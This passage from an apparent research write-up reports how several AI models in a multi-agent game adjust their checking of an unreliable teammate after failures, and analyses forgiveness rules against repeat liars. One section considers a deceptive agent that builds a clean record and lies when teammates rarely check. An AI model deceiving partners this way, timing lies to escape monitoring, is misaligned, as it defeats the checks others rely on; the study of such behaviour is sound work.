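| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks, D always right | Checks, D wrong in the first game only | Share of checks on D, no memory | Share on D after one failure |
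|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

With a reliable partner, the first four models cut their checking by about 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini cut it by about 40%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely cut it at all. Constant checking didn't keep Flash's agents safe. They volunteered so rarely that 99% of their deaths came from the random eliminations, and they had the lowest score in every condition.

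Chen reports that trust recovered more slowly after a failure than it had first grown. When a partner had a clean record, the models checked it less within a few games. After an early failure, checking fell only gradually, and for most models it hadn't reached the same low level by the eleventh game. One failure in the first game kept Gemini 3.1 Pro's checking at its baseline for the next ten games. Opus and GPT-5.1 ended up between their baseline and the level they reached with a reliable partner. Sonnet's total was the same as if D had never failed.

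After a single failure by D, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed much more of their checking at D, while the two Claude models continued to spread theirs across the team, including teammates that had made no mistake. But when D failed in both of the first two games, both Claude models aimed more than half of their checks at D.

The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. Chen compared failures in games 1 and 2 with failures in games 1 and 5. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D when the failures were adjacent and 24% when they were spread apart. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks barely changed, so adjacent failures made the agents more suspicious of D without making them more cautious overall.

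Part of this difference comes from how Chen calculated the averages, which leave out the games in which D was wrong. All nine remaining games come after both failures when the failures are adjacent, but three of the nine come after only the first when they are spread out. If Opus behaved in those three games as it did after a single failure, it aimed about 43% of its checks at D in the six games after both failures, which is closer to 53%. The same correction barely changes Sonnet's figure.

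An agent that only counted successes and failures would trust D equally in both cases. By the standard estimate described earlier, nine right answers and two wrong ones give a 77% chance that the next is right, whatever their order. An agent that gave more weight to recent games would trust D less after the spread failures, because the second failure came later. The Claude models instead trusted D less after two failures in a row. Chen suggests that the models remember a partner as a brief story, and that consecutive failures are more likely to make it a story about an unreliable partner.

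A good record before the failures led some models to aim a smaller share of their checks at D afterward, and others a larger share. When D failed in games 4 and 5 instead of 1 and 2, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D in the last three games instead of 55%. The share was 92% instead of 82% for GPT-5.1, and 43% instead of 21% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen ran each pattern of failures only ten times, and the fully reliable partner five times, so differences between models are tentative.

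### An unreliable partner and a dishonest one

D was unreliable, but nothing in the experiment showed that it was deceptive. It gained nothing from its wrong answers. The agents never saw those answers and could infer a problem only when another agent reached a different result or a volunteer died. Chen's results therefore show how models respond to a partner that fails, whatever the reason.

Some of this should carry over to lies. A victim often can't tell a lie from an error, and paying to check a report protects it against both. Checking also lets a former liar prove itself without exposing the victim to another false report.

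Recovery may be quite different when the victim knows that its partner lied on purpose. D's later successes were good evidence that it had become reliable, because its script didn't depend on who was checking. A liar's true reports are weaker evidence, since it may be telling the truth to regain trust and can wait to lie again until nobody is checking. With a reliable D, GPT-5.1's agents checked D's puzzle only about once in 17 games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's never did. A deceptive D with a clean record could have lied with almost no risk that anyone would catch the lie before using the password. Testing this would require a D that gains from wrong answers and can see how often its teammates check.

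### Forgiving repeat offenders

A rule that restores trust quickly after one lie can make repeated lying profitable. For each rule, the table shows what a repeat liar earns on average in the running example if its victim follows that rule and acts on every report. Honesty would earn each agent 3.

| Victim's rule | Liar's pattern | Liar's average | Victim's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict or contrite tit-for-tat | Lies every round | 2 | 2 |
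| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 0.25 | Lies every round | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| Pavlov or Forgiver | Lies every round | 3.5 | 1 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Lies every other round | 4 | 1.5 |

Forgiver did well in Pal and colleagues' tournaments among the five models, where the strategies they inferred from Claude Sonnet 4 won 12 of 15. But most of the other strategies were cooperative too, so the wins are weak evidence of how Forgiver would do against habitual defectors. In Pal and colleagues' game, an opponent that always defects against Forgiver alternates between earning 5 and 1. That averages 3, the same as cooperating, but the 5 comes first, so constant defection is the better reply if the game has any chance of ending after each round.

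The victim can limit this by forgiving only a certain number of offences. Suppose honest agents make an error in 1% of rounds, and B forgives up to three false reports in each block of 100 rounds but permanently stops listening at the fourth. An honest partner exceeds the limit in about 2% of blocks, so the relationship lasts more than 5,000 rounds on average before errors end it. Without any forgiveness, it would last about 100 rounds. A liar that sends three false reports in every block gains 6 per block, and B loses 9 of the 300 it would earn from an honest partner.

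A fixed allowance works less well when some rounds matter more than others, because a liar can save its three lies for the most important ones. B can instead limit the total loss it will forgive, so that a false report in a round that counts ten times as much uses up ten times as much of the allowance. B can also pay to check the reports on which it has the most to lose, even from a partner that has regained its trust.
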